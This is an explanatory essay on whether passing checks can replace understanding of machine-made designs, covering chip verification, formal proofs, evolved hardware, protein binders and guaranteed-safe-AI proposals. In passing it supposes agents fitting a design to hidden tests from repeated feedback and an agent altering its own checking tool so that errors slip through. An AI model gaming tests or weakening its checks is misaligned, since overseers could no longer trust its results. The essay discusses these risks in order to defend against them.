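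Suppose the specification of the small circuit says "output 1 when a and b or c". The customer means a AND (b OR c), but an agent reads it as (a AND b) OR c. It uses this reading to write the RTL and then to work out the expected results for its testbench.

The two readings differ when a is 0 and c is 1, which is two of the eight possible inputs. The agent's testbench can try all eight and reach 100% coverage, and every test will still pass because the expected results are wrong for the same two inputs. Synthesis and layout then preserve the error, so equivalence checking and LVS pass too.

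Engineers can judge a testbench by putting deliberate faults, called mutants, into a correct design and seeing whether the tests reject them. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) explains that a testbench can accept the correct design and still miss these faults. Mutation testing exposes such weak tests, but if the "correct" design and the tests are based on the same misreading of the customer's requirements, the agent's testbench will reject every mutant that behaves differently from that design, including one that happens to do what the customer wanted.

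CorrectBench, a system described in *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (2026), generates several designs from the same specification. If most of them disagree with the testbench, it treats the testbench as probably wrong and has a language model repair it. This works when the designs contain different random errors. If they all implement the same misreading of "a and b or c", CorrectBench could replace a correct test with a wrong one.

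*A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (2026) generates tests from the specification without showing the test writer the RTL. This keeps errors in the RTL out of the tests, but both can still be based on the same misreading of the specification. The system also writes its RTL from an intermediate description of the design, and if that description is wrong, regenerating the RTL doesn't help.

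Another option is to have a language model write a reference program in Python. In *AutoVeriFix* (2025), GPT-4's programs were correct for 98.6% of the tasks in one benchmark. If a chip had 100 modules and each module's program independently had the same chance of being correct, all 100 would be correct about 24% of the time. Newer models probably do better, but real modules are often harder than benchmark tasks.

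### Which files have to come from elsewhere

A reference has to be independent of the agent, meaning that the agent can't change it and that it doesn't come from the agent's own reading of the specification. Locking the file prevents tampering but doesn't correct mistakes already in it.

| File | What an error or edit could hide | Suitable source |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A chip that does the wrong job | The people who will use the chip |
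| Tests and expected results | A mistake in the RTL | An existing simulator or a separate team |
| Timing constraints | A signal that arrives too late | Engineers responsible for the whole chip |
| Cell timing tables | A gate slower than the tool assumes | The library's supplier, with measurements from real chips |
| Rule deck and extraction file | A shape that prints badly or a wrong connection | The factory |
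| Waivers, scripts and tool settings | A violation that the tool skipped or left out of its report | The signoff team |

An agent can still help write any of these files. It can write all of the RTL if the tests come from somewhere else, as VerCore's comparison with Spike shows. A new kind of chip may have no equivalent of Spike, so someone would have to write a reference from scratch. Using a second language model would be cheaper than hiring a second team, but models trained on similar text may misread the same sentences.

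People also need to limit how often the agent sees the results of the final tests. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents ran 115 simulations while developing a processor. If every simulation had used the same hidden tests and returned a pass or fail, the agents could gradually have fitted the design to those tests. A final set of tests gives stronger evidence if the agent gets no feedback from it until the design is finished.

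The checking software needs protection too. Ghose, Kahng and colleagues (2026) propose agents that both run OpenROAD, an open-source set of layout tools, and improve its code. An agent could speed up a timing tool by dropping a rare case that matters, and every later report would contain the same error. The signoff team can guard against this by running the final checks with a released version of the tool that the agent has never been able to edit.

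## Machine-made designs in other fields, from fully to barely checkable

Computer programs also produce mathematical methods, machine code, antennas and proteins whose form nobody can fully explain. A checker can prove that some of these designs are correct. People have to build and measure the others, and the measurements may cover only a few of the properties that matter.

### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

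A matrix is a table of numbers. The usual way to multiply two 2×2 matrices, A and B, takes eight multiplications, two for each entry of the product C. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven. Here a12 means the entry in row 1, column 2 of A:

| Seven products | Entries of C |
|---|---|
| m1 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22) | c11 = m1 + m4 − m5 + m7 |
| m2 = (a21 + a22) b11 | c12 = m3 + m5 |
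| m3 = a11 (b12 − b22) | c21 = m2 + m4 |
| m4 = a22 (b21 − b11) | c22 = m1 − m2 + m3 + m6 |
| m5 = (a11 + a12) b22 | |
| m6 = (a21 − a11)(b11 + b12) | |
| m7 = (a12 − a22)(b21 + b22) | |

It is hard to see why this works by looking at it, but anyone can confirm it by expanding the brackets. For the top right entry:

c12 = m3 + m5 = a11b12 − a11b22 + a11b22 + a12b22 = a11b12 + a12b22

The two middle terms cancel, leaving the correct formula. The other three entries work out the same way. Because the expansion uses letters instead of particular numbers, it holds for every pair of matrices.

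The expansion also never changes the order of an a and a b in a product, so each letter can stand for a block of numbers. A 4×4 matrix consists of four 2×2 blocks, so Strassen's method can multiply two 4×4 matrices with seven block multiplications. Each of these takes seven ordinary multiplications, for a total of 49.

In 2025 Google's AlphaEvolve, the agent that also simplified a TPU circuit, found a scheme for multiplying matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The agent had written a search program that started from random coefficients and gradually adjusted them. Coefficients found this way are approximate, so Novikov and colleagues rounded each one to the nearest integer or half-integer before testing the scheme.

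Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* gives the identity that such a scheme has to satisfy. With 48 products it is:

AB = L1(A) R1(B) P1 + L2(A) R2(B) P2 + … + L48(A) R48(B) P48

Each L is a weighted sum of A's entries, each R is a weighted sum of B's entries, and each P gives the weight of the product of L and R in each entry of the answer, C. To check the identity, a program computes the coefficient of every product of an A entry and a B entry in every entry of C. Of these 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 coefficients, exactly 64 must be 1 and the rest must be 0. A computer can do this in a moment, and the check is the same however the weights were found.

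A pass proves that the scheme multiplies correctly, but whether it is a record depends on which earlier methods count. Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve the first method to find a "rank-48 algorithm" for complex 4×4 matrices. *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* objects that this wording could mislead readers into thinking that nobody could previously multiply such matrices with fewer than 49 multiplications. Novikov and colleagues say in a footnote that such methods already existed, but that they don't work on blocks and so can't be used repeatedly on larger matrices.

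Passing the check also does not prove that 48 multiplications is the minimum for 4×4 matrices. Mathematicians have proved that seven is the minimum for 2×2 matrices. For 3×3 matrices, the best known method uses 23 multiplications, and the minimum is still unknown. Epoch AI lists finding a 47-multiplication scheme for 4×4 matrices as an open problem and says few people believe that 48 is the best possible.

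People have since improved the scheme without reducing the count. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) gives a version whose coefficients are ordinary fractions, and *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) gives a more accurate one. An engineer might value accuracy more than saving a multiplication, so even a proof that 48 is the minimum wouldn't settle which scheme to use.

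Exact checking is harder when the answer isn't a whole number. The time needed to multiply two very large n×n matrices grows roughly as n^ω, and nobody knows the smallest possible ω. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) used the agent to improve a program that searches for smaller upper bounds on ω. The search used ordinary computer arithmetic, which makes small rounding errors, so a separate program converted the result to fractions and repeated the calculation exactly. It replaced each logarithm with a fraction rounded in the safe direction, so that rounding could weaken the proven bound slightly but not make it false.

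### A 200-terabyte proof

Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, used a SAT solver to answer a question about colouring numbers. They asked whether, for every n, you can colour each whole number from 1 to n red or blue without giving all three numbers in any Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5 (3² + 4² = 5²), the same colour.

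They gave each number a variable that is true if the number is red. Each triple then adds two conditions. For 3, 4 and 5 they are:

(x3 or x4 or x5) and (not x3 or not x4 or not x5)

The first condition rules out three blue numbers and the second rules out three red ones. For n = 7,825 there are 18,944 conditions. The researchers dropped any triple containing a number that appears in no other triple, since you can always colour that number last, and this left 14,672 conditions. They split the problem into a million cases and solved them in about two days on 800 processor cores.

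The solver found a colouring for 7,824 and proved that none exists for 7,825. Anyone can check the colouring in a second. The impossibility proof takes up almost 200 terabytes, but the researchers published a 68-gigabyte file from which others can reconstruct it. Each step of the proof adds or removes a condition, and a checker confirms that no step could make a solvable set of conditions unsolvable. Since the last step is a contradiction, the original conditions have no solution.

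A certifying algorithm produces an easily checked certificate with every answer. One example is a program that decides whether the points of a network can be coloured with two colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. If the answer is yes, the program can output the colouring. If the answer is no, it can output a loop with an odd number of points, since two colours cannot alternate all the way around such a loop.

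A certificate can be checked even if it explains nothing. Heule and colleagues say that, from a human point of view, proofs from SAT solvers are "a giant heap of random information." *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) confirmed all million cases with a checker that had been formally proved correct. The final check took 2,608 processor-days, about five times the 508 needed to solve the problem again.

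The result still depends on whether someone translated the question into the right conditions. Leaving out a triple by mistake wouldn't invalidate the impossibility proof, because adding it back could only make colouring harder. But if the conditions included three numbers that aren't a Pythagorean triple, the contradiction might have come from that mistake.

The colouring shows that 7,824 is achievable and the proof shows that 7,825 isn't, so 7,824 is the best possible result. For a full-size chip placement, nobody has proved that a better one is impossible.

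### A register allocator that nobody has to trust

In software, the closest parallel to a learned placer is probably the register allocator, a part of a compiler. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor. The program can use any number of variables, but the processor has only a few registers, its fastest storage. The allocator decides where each variable goes at each point in the program, and moves some to slower memory when the registers run out.

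Like a placer, an allocator assigns many objects to limited space and can use a complicated search to do it. Good choices make the program faster. But unlike a bad macro placement, a bad allocation can also change what the program computes, for example by overwriting a value that a later instruction needs.

Compiler writers can prove that a register allocator is correct for every program, or they can leave it unproved and check each of its results. The second approach, called translation validation, is much like equivalence checking for chips. Rideau and Leroy (2010) took this approach in *Validating Register Allocation and Spilling*, building a checker for CompCert, a C compiler with a formal proof of correctness.

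The checker compares the code before and after allocation. Suppose a function receives a in register R1 and b in register R2, and has to return (a + b) × a:

| Original code | Correct allocation | Faulty allocation |
|---|---|---|
| t = a + b | R2 = R1 + R2 | R1 = R1 + R2 |
| u = t × a | R1 = R2 × R1 | R1 = R1 × R1 |
| return u | return R1 | return R1 |

The checker works backwards, tracking which register must hold which variable. In the correct allocation, R1 must hold u at the end, so before the multiplication R1 must hold a and R2 must hold t. The addition puts t into R2 and doesn't change R1, so at the start R1 must hold a and R2 must hold b. The allocation passes because both registers hold those variables at the start.

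In the faulty allocation, the multiplication needs both t and a in R1, but the addition has just overwritten a with t, so the checker rejects the allocation. The faulty code computes (a + b)², which is right when b is 0, so a test with b = 0 would have missed the error.

The checker also needs a list of which new instructions correspond to which old ones. The allocator supplies this list, and the checker verifies it. The list works as a small certificate that makes the check easier without explaining why the allocator assigned R2 rather than R5.

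Rideau and Leroy proved with Coq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, that any allocation their checker accepts behaves exactly like the original code, provided the C language defines the program's behaviour. The checker is about 350 lines long and its proof 900, while a complete proof of CompCert's original allocator took more than 10,000. In tests, the checker raised no false alarms and found several mistakes in the researchers' own new allocator. It added about 6% to the compiling time.

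The checker's main weakness is that it could in principle reject a correct allocation. The compiler would then stop without producing a program, which is inconvenient but safe. Other compiler writers have used checkers to find bugs before release, for example by feeding random programs to an allocator for the Cranelift compiler and checking every result (cfallin, 2021).

Passing the check doesn't show that an allocation produces fast code. CompCert's older allocator handled variables that didn't fit in registers in the simplest way, storing each one in memory after every change and loading it back before every use. Its output would pass the check despite the extra memory traffic. To compare two allocators, engineers have to measure how fast the compiled programs run, much as they compare placements after routing. Finding the best allocation is NP-hard in general, so they normally can't say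 how far either allocator's result is from the optimum.

### OpenAI's proofs with and without Lean

In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics manuscripts written by a model that wasn't publicly available. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that many of them come with proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

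OpenAI had released ten results that August in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. According to a passage thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a model found the arguments and people then used it to turn them into manuscripts. Afterwards, the model translated each argument into Lean.

Lean's core is a small program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier steps and the basic rules of mathematics. If a proof passes, nobody needs to trust the model that wrote it. Someone still has to check that the theorem in the Lean file is the one the manuscript claims. For example, Lean's subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A statement that uses this subtraction carelessly can be much easier to prove than the one the mathematician intended. Readers also have to ask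 Lean to list what a proof assumes, because a Lean file can add assumptions of its own.

This is far less work than checking a long proof by hand, but it takes some expertise. It also doesn't confirm every sentence of the manuscript, which might explain the argument badly or contain a mistake that isn't in the Lean version.

Without a Lean proof, experts have to read the whole argument. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about the company's attempts at ten research-level problems, says that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Experts can overlook a gap, particularly in a long argument from a model that writes confidently whether or not it is right.

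The model's error rate therefore matters for manuscripts without a Lean proof. Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI didn't say in August how many other problems it had tried without success. Those failures don't affect whether a theorem is true if Lean has checked its proof. But if 10% of a model's convincing-looking arguments were wrong, a batch of 200 unchecked manuscripts would contain about 20 false proofs, and readers wouldn't know which ones.

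Some of the theorems are bounds, which someone may be able to improve. One of the August results gives new upper limits on how densely spheres can fill a high-dimensional space. Lean can confirm that no packing is denser than the new limit, but showing that the limit can't be lowered would require a separate proof.

### NASA's evolved antenna

Engineers can calculate an antenna's signal from the laws of electromagnetism, then build the antenna and measure the result, but no one can prove symbolically that the design works.

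NASA launched three small satellites for its Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission on 22 March 2006. A team designed the satellites' antennas with evolutionary algorithms, which make random changes to a set of designs, score the results and build the next set from the highest scorers. Hornby, Lohn and Linden report that they used two such algorithms and built the best antenna from each. Both antennas outperformed the one the mission's contractor had designed by hand, which Lohn, Hornby and colleagues describe as a quadrifilar helix, a spiral of four wires.

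The satellites' planned orbit then changed, and so did the antenna's requirements. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* says that the team needed only minimal changes to the algorithms, mostly to how they scored designs. Within a month, according to NASA Tech Briefs, the team had designed, built and tested two new antennas. NASA approved one, and it was among the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

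Engineers measure the antenna's signal and compare it with the mission's requirements. They measure in a limited number of directions, but they can roughly infer the strength in between, because the signal from an antenna not much larger than its wavelength changes gradually with direction. If the signal is comfortably strong at 50 and 55 degrees, it can't disappear at 52. In a digital circuit, nearby inputs can behave differently. The Pentium divided most numbers correctly but got others wrong that were almost identical, so testing nearby values gave little protection.

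A successful test shows that the antenna met the requirements under the test conditions, but not how much better another antenna could have been. The team's antenna beat one hand-made design, and a different contractor might have built a better one.

### Princeton's radio chips

Researchers at Princeton University and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras designed radio chips in a similar way. The chips, which they described in December 2024, are for millimetre-wave signals, which have much higher frequencies than most mobile-phone signals. Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'* reports that their system did in hours work that would take people weeks.

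At these frequencies, the shape of a piece of metal affects how it stores, filters and radiates energy. MathWorks quotes the lead researcher, Kaushik Sengupta, as saying that conventional designers put such elements together "piece by piece" so that the signal flows as they intend. His team instead specified the behaviour they wanted and searched for a shape that would produce it, using a neural network to predict each shape's behaviour quickly. The resulting patches of metal look almost random, and The Engineer quotes Sengupta as saying that "humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better".

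The network's prediction has the same role as AlphaChip's proxy cost. If it is wrong, either a slower electromagnetic simulation or measurements of the finished chip should expose the error. The team manufactured several designs and found that they worked.

Some of the standard chip checks would help little here. DRC can still test whether the factory can print the shapes. But an ordinary extraction tool represents a wire by its resistance and capacitance, which isn't enough for a patch of metal that works as an antenna or a filter. LVS is also hard to apply, because an irregular patch doesn't divide neatly into the components of a schematic. Engineers therefore have to rely more on simulation and on measuring real chips.

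Sengupta also said the structures created "previously unachievable performance". They may outperform the designs people had tried, but that wouldn't show that a conventional design couldn't match them. No one knows how much further the performance could improve, either.

Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025) announced a grant of nearly $10 million for a programme led by Sengupta to automate the design of radio chips. AInauten's *AI Is Designing Radio Chips That Humans Couldn't Even Imagine* says Sengupta's group now uses reinforcement learning and searches over the circuit's structure as well as its metal shapes, but cautions that this account comes from the laboratory that did the work.

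### Proteins designed to bind a target

A binder is a protein that attaches to a particular target, such as a molecule on the surface of a cancer cell. A drug might use one to block the target or deliver something to it. Researchers can calculate how a new protein will probably fold and whether it will bind, but not reliably enough to replace an experiment.

BindCraft, published in 2025, is a program that designs proteins to attach to a chosen target. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* explains that BindCraft starts with a random protein sequence and uses AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts protein structures, to predict how the protein would attach to the target. It then changes the sequence repeatedly to increase AlphaFold2's confidence in the prediction. Other programs revise the sequence and filter the candidates.

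A high confidence score from AlphaFold2 is weak evidence by itself that a protein will bind its target, because the design program searched for sequences that AlphaFold2 scores highly. Some of them may bind, but others may score highly only because of errors in the network. Researchers can test binding without relying on the network by making the protein, mixing it with the target and measuring how strongly the two attach.

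They usually report the strength as a dissociation constant, K, the concentration of binder at which half of the target molecules have a binder attached. If there is much more binder than target, the fraction of the target that is bound is:

fraction bound = concentration / (concentration + K)

At a binder concentration of 10 nanomolar, about 91% of the target is bound if K is 1 nanomolar (a very low concentration), and about 1% if K is 1,000 nanomolar.

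The developers of BindCraft report that 10% to 100% of designs worked, depending on the target. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* reports that older methods generally succeeded less than 1% of the time, and less than 0.01% for some targets. For *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* (2023), researchers generated about two million designs for each target and tested around 20,000 of them.

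The improvement makes small experiments worthwhile. If each design independently has a 10% chance of working, a laboratory that tests 15 designs has a 79% chance of finding at least one binder. At 1% per design, the chance is 14%.

*BoltzGen*, which describes a newer program, reports tests on nine targets unlike any protein with a known bound structure. The researchers tested at most 15 designs of small antibody-like proteins per target and found strong binders for six of the nine targets (66%). This figure isn't comparable with BindCraft's, which are shares of designs rather than targets. With only nine targets, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to over 90%.

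Independent results are more mixed. *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides* used unmodified BindCraft to design peptides, which are shorter than proteins. BindCraft produced working binders for MDM2, a protein involved in cancer, and for one site on the protein WDR5. But the researchers detected no binding for the peptides designed against PD-1/PD-L1, a pair of proteins that many cancer drugs target. The program's output did not reliably predict which designs would fail, so the researchers could find out only by testing them.

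Even a perfect binding test covers only one of the properties a drug needs. The human body makes many thousands of proteins, and a binder might attach to one that the laboratory didn't test. The binder might also provoke an immune attack, break down too quickly, or fail to reach the right tissue. Strong binding can itself cause problems, because a surface that sticks well to the target may also make copies of the binder stick to each other. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* found this trade-off in binders for the virus that causes COVID-19.

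Researchers are also building designed binders into more complicated treatments. *Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimaeric antigen receptors* describes designing binders for use in receptors that direct immune cells towards multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The binders target BCMA, a protein unusually common on the cancer's cells. Measuring how strongly a binder attaches to BCMA can't show whether an immune cell carrying it will kill cancer cells, or whether it will also attack healthy ones. That takes tests on cells, then animals, then patients, and rare side effects may appear only after thousands of people have been treated.

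No one can say how close a binder is to the best possible one. There are far too many sequences to test, and the strongest binder might not be the safest drug.

### Thompson's evolved circuit

People understand electronics better than biology, but a 1996 experiment suggests that this is only part of why chips are easier to check than proteins. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit directly on a chip, and the digital model of the chip couldn't account for the result.

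Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, let an evolutionary algorithm configure 100 logic cells in one corner of an FPGA. The circuit had to output one steady voltage for a 1 kHz input and another for a 10 kHz input. It had no clock or outside components to measure time with. A signal passes through each cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower input lasts a million nanoseconds.

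Each configuration was a string of 1,800 bits. The program loaded 50 of them onto the chip in turn, scored each one by its real output voltage and combined the best to make the next 50. After about 4,100 rounds, which Thompson calls generations, the circuit worked perfectly as far as he could see. The whole run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

Thompson then held as many cells' outputs constant as he could without affecting the result, and found that only 32 cells mattered. Several of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held their outputs constant. He suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or through electromagnetic fields.

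The circuit also depended on temperature and on its position on the chip. It worked over the 10 °C range in which it had evolved, but made occasional errors when the chip was hotter or colder. When Thompson loaded the same configuration into another part of the chip, its score fell by about 7%. After another 100 generations there, the algorithm found a configuration that worked perfectly.

DRC would have found nothing wrong with this circuit, because the FPGA was an ordinary manufactured chip with legal shapes. The other checks depend on rules that human designers follow and the algorithm did not:

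| Design convention | Check that depends on it | What Thompson's circuit did |
|---|---|---|
| Components affect each other only through the wires in the netlist | LVS | Cells with no path to the output affected it |
| Voltages between 0 and 1 don't carry information | Equivalence checking | It probably used the voltages in between |
| A clock sets the timing, and registers interrupt every loop | Static timing analysis | It had no clock, and signals ran around many loops |
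| Cells work at every permitted temperature and voltage | Timing checks at the corners | It relied on the exact delays of particular cells |

An ordinary logic optimiser would probably have deleted the cells with no path to the output, and the real circuit would then have stopped working properly. An equivalence checker would not have flagged the deletion, because such cells can't affect the output in the digital model.

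Thompson explains that conventional designers accept such restrictions because predicting a circuit without them would mean calculating the electrical interactions of every piece of metal and silicon at once. Instead, they divide the circuit into small parts, limit how the parts can affect each other, and build larger parts from those. This makes the circuit possible to design and lets tools check one cell, path or register at a time.

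The restrictions may make circuits larger. Thompson thinks a human designer would have needed significantly more silicon for the same task, although he concedes that a brilliant one might prove him wrong. Designers of digital chips generally accept larger circuits in return for ones that work the same way on millions of chips.

AlphaChip's placements can be checked because the program works within these conventions. It can put a memory in a place that no engineer would choose, but it can't remove the clock or design a circuit that relies on unconnected cells interacting. A program that optimised transistors and wires freely for measured performance might do both. To make such circuits dependable, Thompson proposed scoring every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. He wasn't certain this would work, because no set of tests could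 include every combination of conditions.

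## Whether passing checks can stand in for understanding

Engineers can use AlphaChip's unexplained layouts because signoff catches the mistakes most likely to ruin a chip. Some AI researchers hope that good enough checks could also let people safely use whatever much more powerful AI systems produce.

### The argument for relying on checks

The argument has three steps:

1. Checking a design is often much easier than producing it.
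2. A sound check, meaning one that never passes a design that breaks the requirement, protects people equally well whoever made the design.
3. People can therefore safely use a design that passes, even if nobody can explain it.

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of Sudoku, which is slow to solve but trivial to check. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, uses the product of two 1,000-digit primes. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but anyone who has them can check them by multiplying them in a split second. Cook thinks an unreliable AI is tolerable for tasks like this.

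The first step of the argument, that checking is easier than designing, doesn't always hold for chips. AlphaChip took under six hours to place a block, while a full design-rule check takes hours to days. But the argument can still work without that step, provided the check is sound and practical to run.

The third step is more doubtful, because a design can meet every written requirement and still do harm. Wei's other example is a website like Instagram, which takes a team years to write, though anyone can quickly see that it works. A visitor can see that the photos load, but not whether a stranger can read private messages.

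### When checking is harder than designing

John Wentworth, who researches how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, argues that checking is not, in general, easier than designing. It is easy to write a program that stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no method can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop.

One reply is that a buyer can require a short proof that a program stops, and reject any program without one. Chip designers do something similar when they put a register in every loop so that the timing tool can analyze the design, and when they reject a design because an equivalence checker returns "unknown". They lose some good designs this way, but the check stays sound.

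Wentworth's objection is harder to answer when it concerns delegation. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* compares his views with those of Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. Wentworth's best guess is that Christiano thinks checking is generally easy, which would make it workable to delegate almost anything. Wentworth disagrees, citing hidden flaws in the goods in his own house. People who side with Christiano reply that a hidden flaw in a refrigerator is a reason not to buy it only if the buyer could more easily have built a better one.

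That seems right for refrigerators, but less so for software, where one hidden flaw could be disastrous. Christiano's side also replies that anyone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in, so a second AI could search for holes and people would only have to check its claims. This would help a lot, but the search could still miss a hole.

Signoff tests the requirements on its list more thoroughly than a search for problems does, because its checks cover every shape in the layout and every input to the logic. Like everyone else, chip engineers still have to search for problems that the listed requirements don't cover.

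### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the most developed version of the optimistic argument. They want to put three things between a powerful AI and the world:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves that the AI or its output meets the specification according to the world model, or at least puts a limit on the probability of failure.

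In timing analysis, the cell delay tables and wire resistances serve as the world model, the constraints file is the specification, and the timing tool is the verifier. The guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues describe doesn't depend on how the AI was built, and it would hold "even if the AI system remains uninterpretable".

They also suggest why a world model might be easier to get than an explanation of the AI. The rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing well, so people may be able to write down the rules of a domain without understanding an AI that has mastered it.

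Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from level 0, which gives no guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. They consider only levels 8 to 10 strong enough. Ordinary testing is near the bottom. Testers spent months on ChatGPT before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day.

Their comparison with bridges gives less support to doing without understanding. They report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that deeper theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. An inspector using that theory to check a design still has to understand the requirements and the materials, including how much load steel can bear, but doesn't need to know why the designer chose a particular shape.

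The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this idea since 2024, at first under Dalrymple. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he dropped a plan to fund a team developing specialised AI for it because general models were improving faster than he had expected. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, reported in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) that £18 million had moved to open-source tools for modelling and proof. She also thought a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind such a "gatekeeper" had become less likely.

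The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, where there is already some evidence that proofs help. Ammann cites seL4, a small operating-system core with a formal proof, which withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Such proofs have taken far more work as systems have grown. ARIA is betting that AI can now do most of that work, but it is too early to say whether it can, because the programme runs until the end of 2027 and ARIA is still inviting proposals on its *Safeguarded AI* page.

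### Errors in the model of the world

Andrew Dickson argues that any error in a model of the physical world carries over into proofs based on it. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes his example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers had a guarantee that bugs in the onboard software wouldn't make the lander fail, but no proof covered the landing, or even a defective transistor in the computer.

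Dalrymple and colleagues accept that models can be wrong, and show how to allow for it in a simple case. Suppose someone proves that a system stays safe for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then:

probability that the real system stays safe ≥ (1 − ε)^n

If ε is 0.001, the guarantee is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. We can't get ε from the proof and have to estimate it from experience. Chip manufacturers can compare their models with measurements of many chips, but nobody has comparable experience of how a society responds to a new kind of AI.

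A model can also be vague but true. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Timing corners are similar, because they treat every transistor as slow without predicting how slow each one is. It is hard to choose a range wide enough to be true and narrow enough to be useful. A model that allowed temperatures up to 500 degrees would almost certainly be right, but hardly any design would pass a check against it.

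The two sides disagree about whether anyone could build such a model for biology. Dickson thinks predicting whether a new virus is harmful would take a simulation of the whole human body. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that showing a virus can't infect people only requires modeling each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and confirming that no pair lets it in. This test would reject some useful gene therapies, much as a cautious spacing rule rejects some wires that would print correctly.

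The reply makes the problem smaller, but it covers only infection of human cells. A toxin gene or a crop-killing virus would need a separate requirement. The approach is also beyond present science, as conceded in the reply. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says such proposals would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He likes the idea of using AI to write formally verified software, but doesn't think it can replace other work on AI safety.

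Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to check the AI. This doesn't seem to follow, because an attacker only has to model one route that works, while a guarantee requires a model that covers all of them.

Their other, better reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least states them so that people can test them. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simpler backup system when they differ. A reader commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* objects that monitoring would be "entirely pointless" if there were really a guarantee. But the guarantee depends on the model, which the monitor tests, so it makes sense to have both.

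People are harder to model than wires or proteins. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for a whole set of possible behaviours instead of predicting one. But if that set included everything a person might do after reading a persuasive message, almost no message would pass the check. Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could build a sound model of human psychology. The post says the approach isn't promising for chatbots and best suits fields with solid science and little chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

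### Neural networks that steer aircraft

A neural-network controller is harder to check than a layout because it keeps making decisions after the check, in situations nobody has tested. The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones on how to avoid other aircraft. Its designers stored the best advice for each situation in a table of over two gigabytes. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table in about three megabytes.

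Each network takes five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and both aircraft's speeds. It scores five pieces of advice: carry on, or make a weak or strong turn to the left or right. It has 300 hidden units, each of which outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise.

A tool can prove properties of such a network by calculating the range of values each unit can output. Suppose a unit outputs h = max(0, 2x − 1) and the network outputs 3 − 2h. If x is between 0 and 1, then h is between 0 and 1, so the output is between 1 and 3 and can never be negative. But ranges can be too loose. If two units both output x, their difference is always 0, but the ranges alone allow anything from −1 to 1. The tool then has to split the problem into cases by which units output 0, and 300 units have 2^300 combinations.

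In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues built a solver called Reluplex that could avoid most of these cases, and tried it on ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. They proved that one of the 45 networks advises a strong right turn whenever another aircraft is 250 to 400 feet away, slightly to the left and flying in almost the opposite direction. Of the other properties, they proved several, found inputs that violated some, and ran out of time on others.

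These proofs are about the advice, so they don't show that two aircraft will never collide. Whether they collide also depends on how the aircraft move, how accurate the sensors are and what the other pilot does. Researchers have since added models of the aircraft's motion, so Dickson's objection applies again.

Newer tools can handle much larger networks if the property they check is narrow enough. An annual competition has included an image classifier with about 138 million weights, but the tools only had to show that changing a few pixels of a given picture wouldn't change its label. Large language models can have hundreds of billions of weights, and nobody knows how to write "does no harm" as a condition on their outputs.

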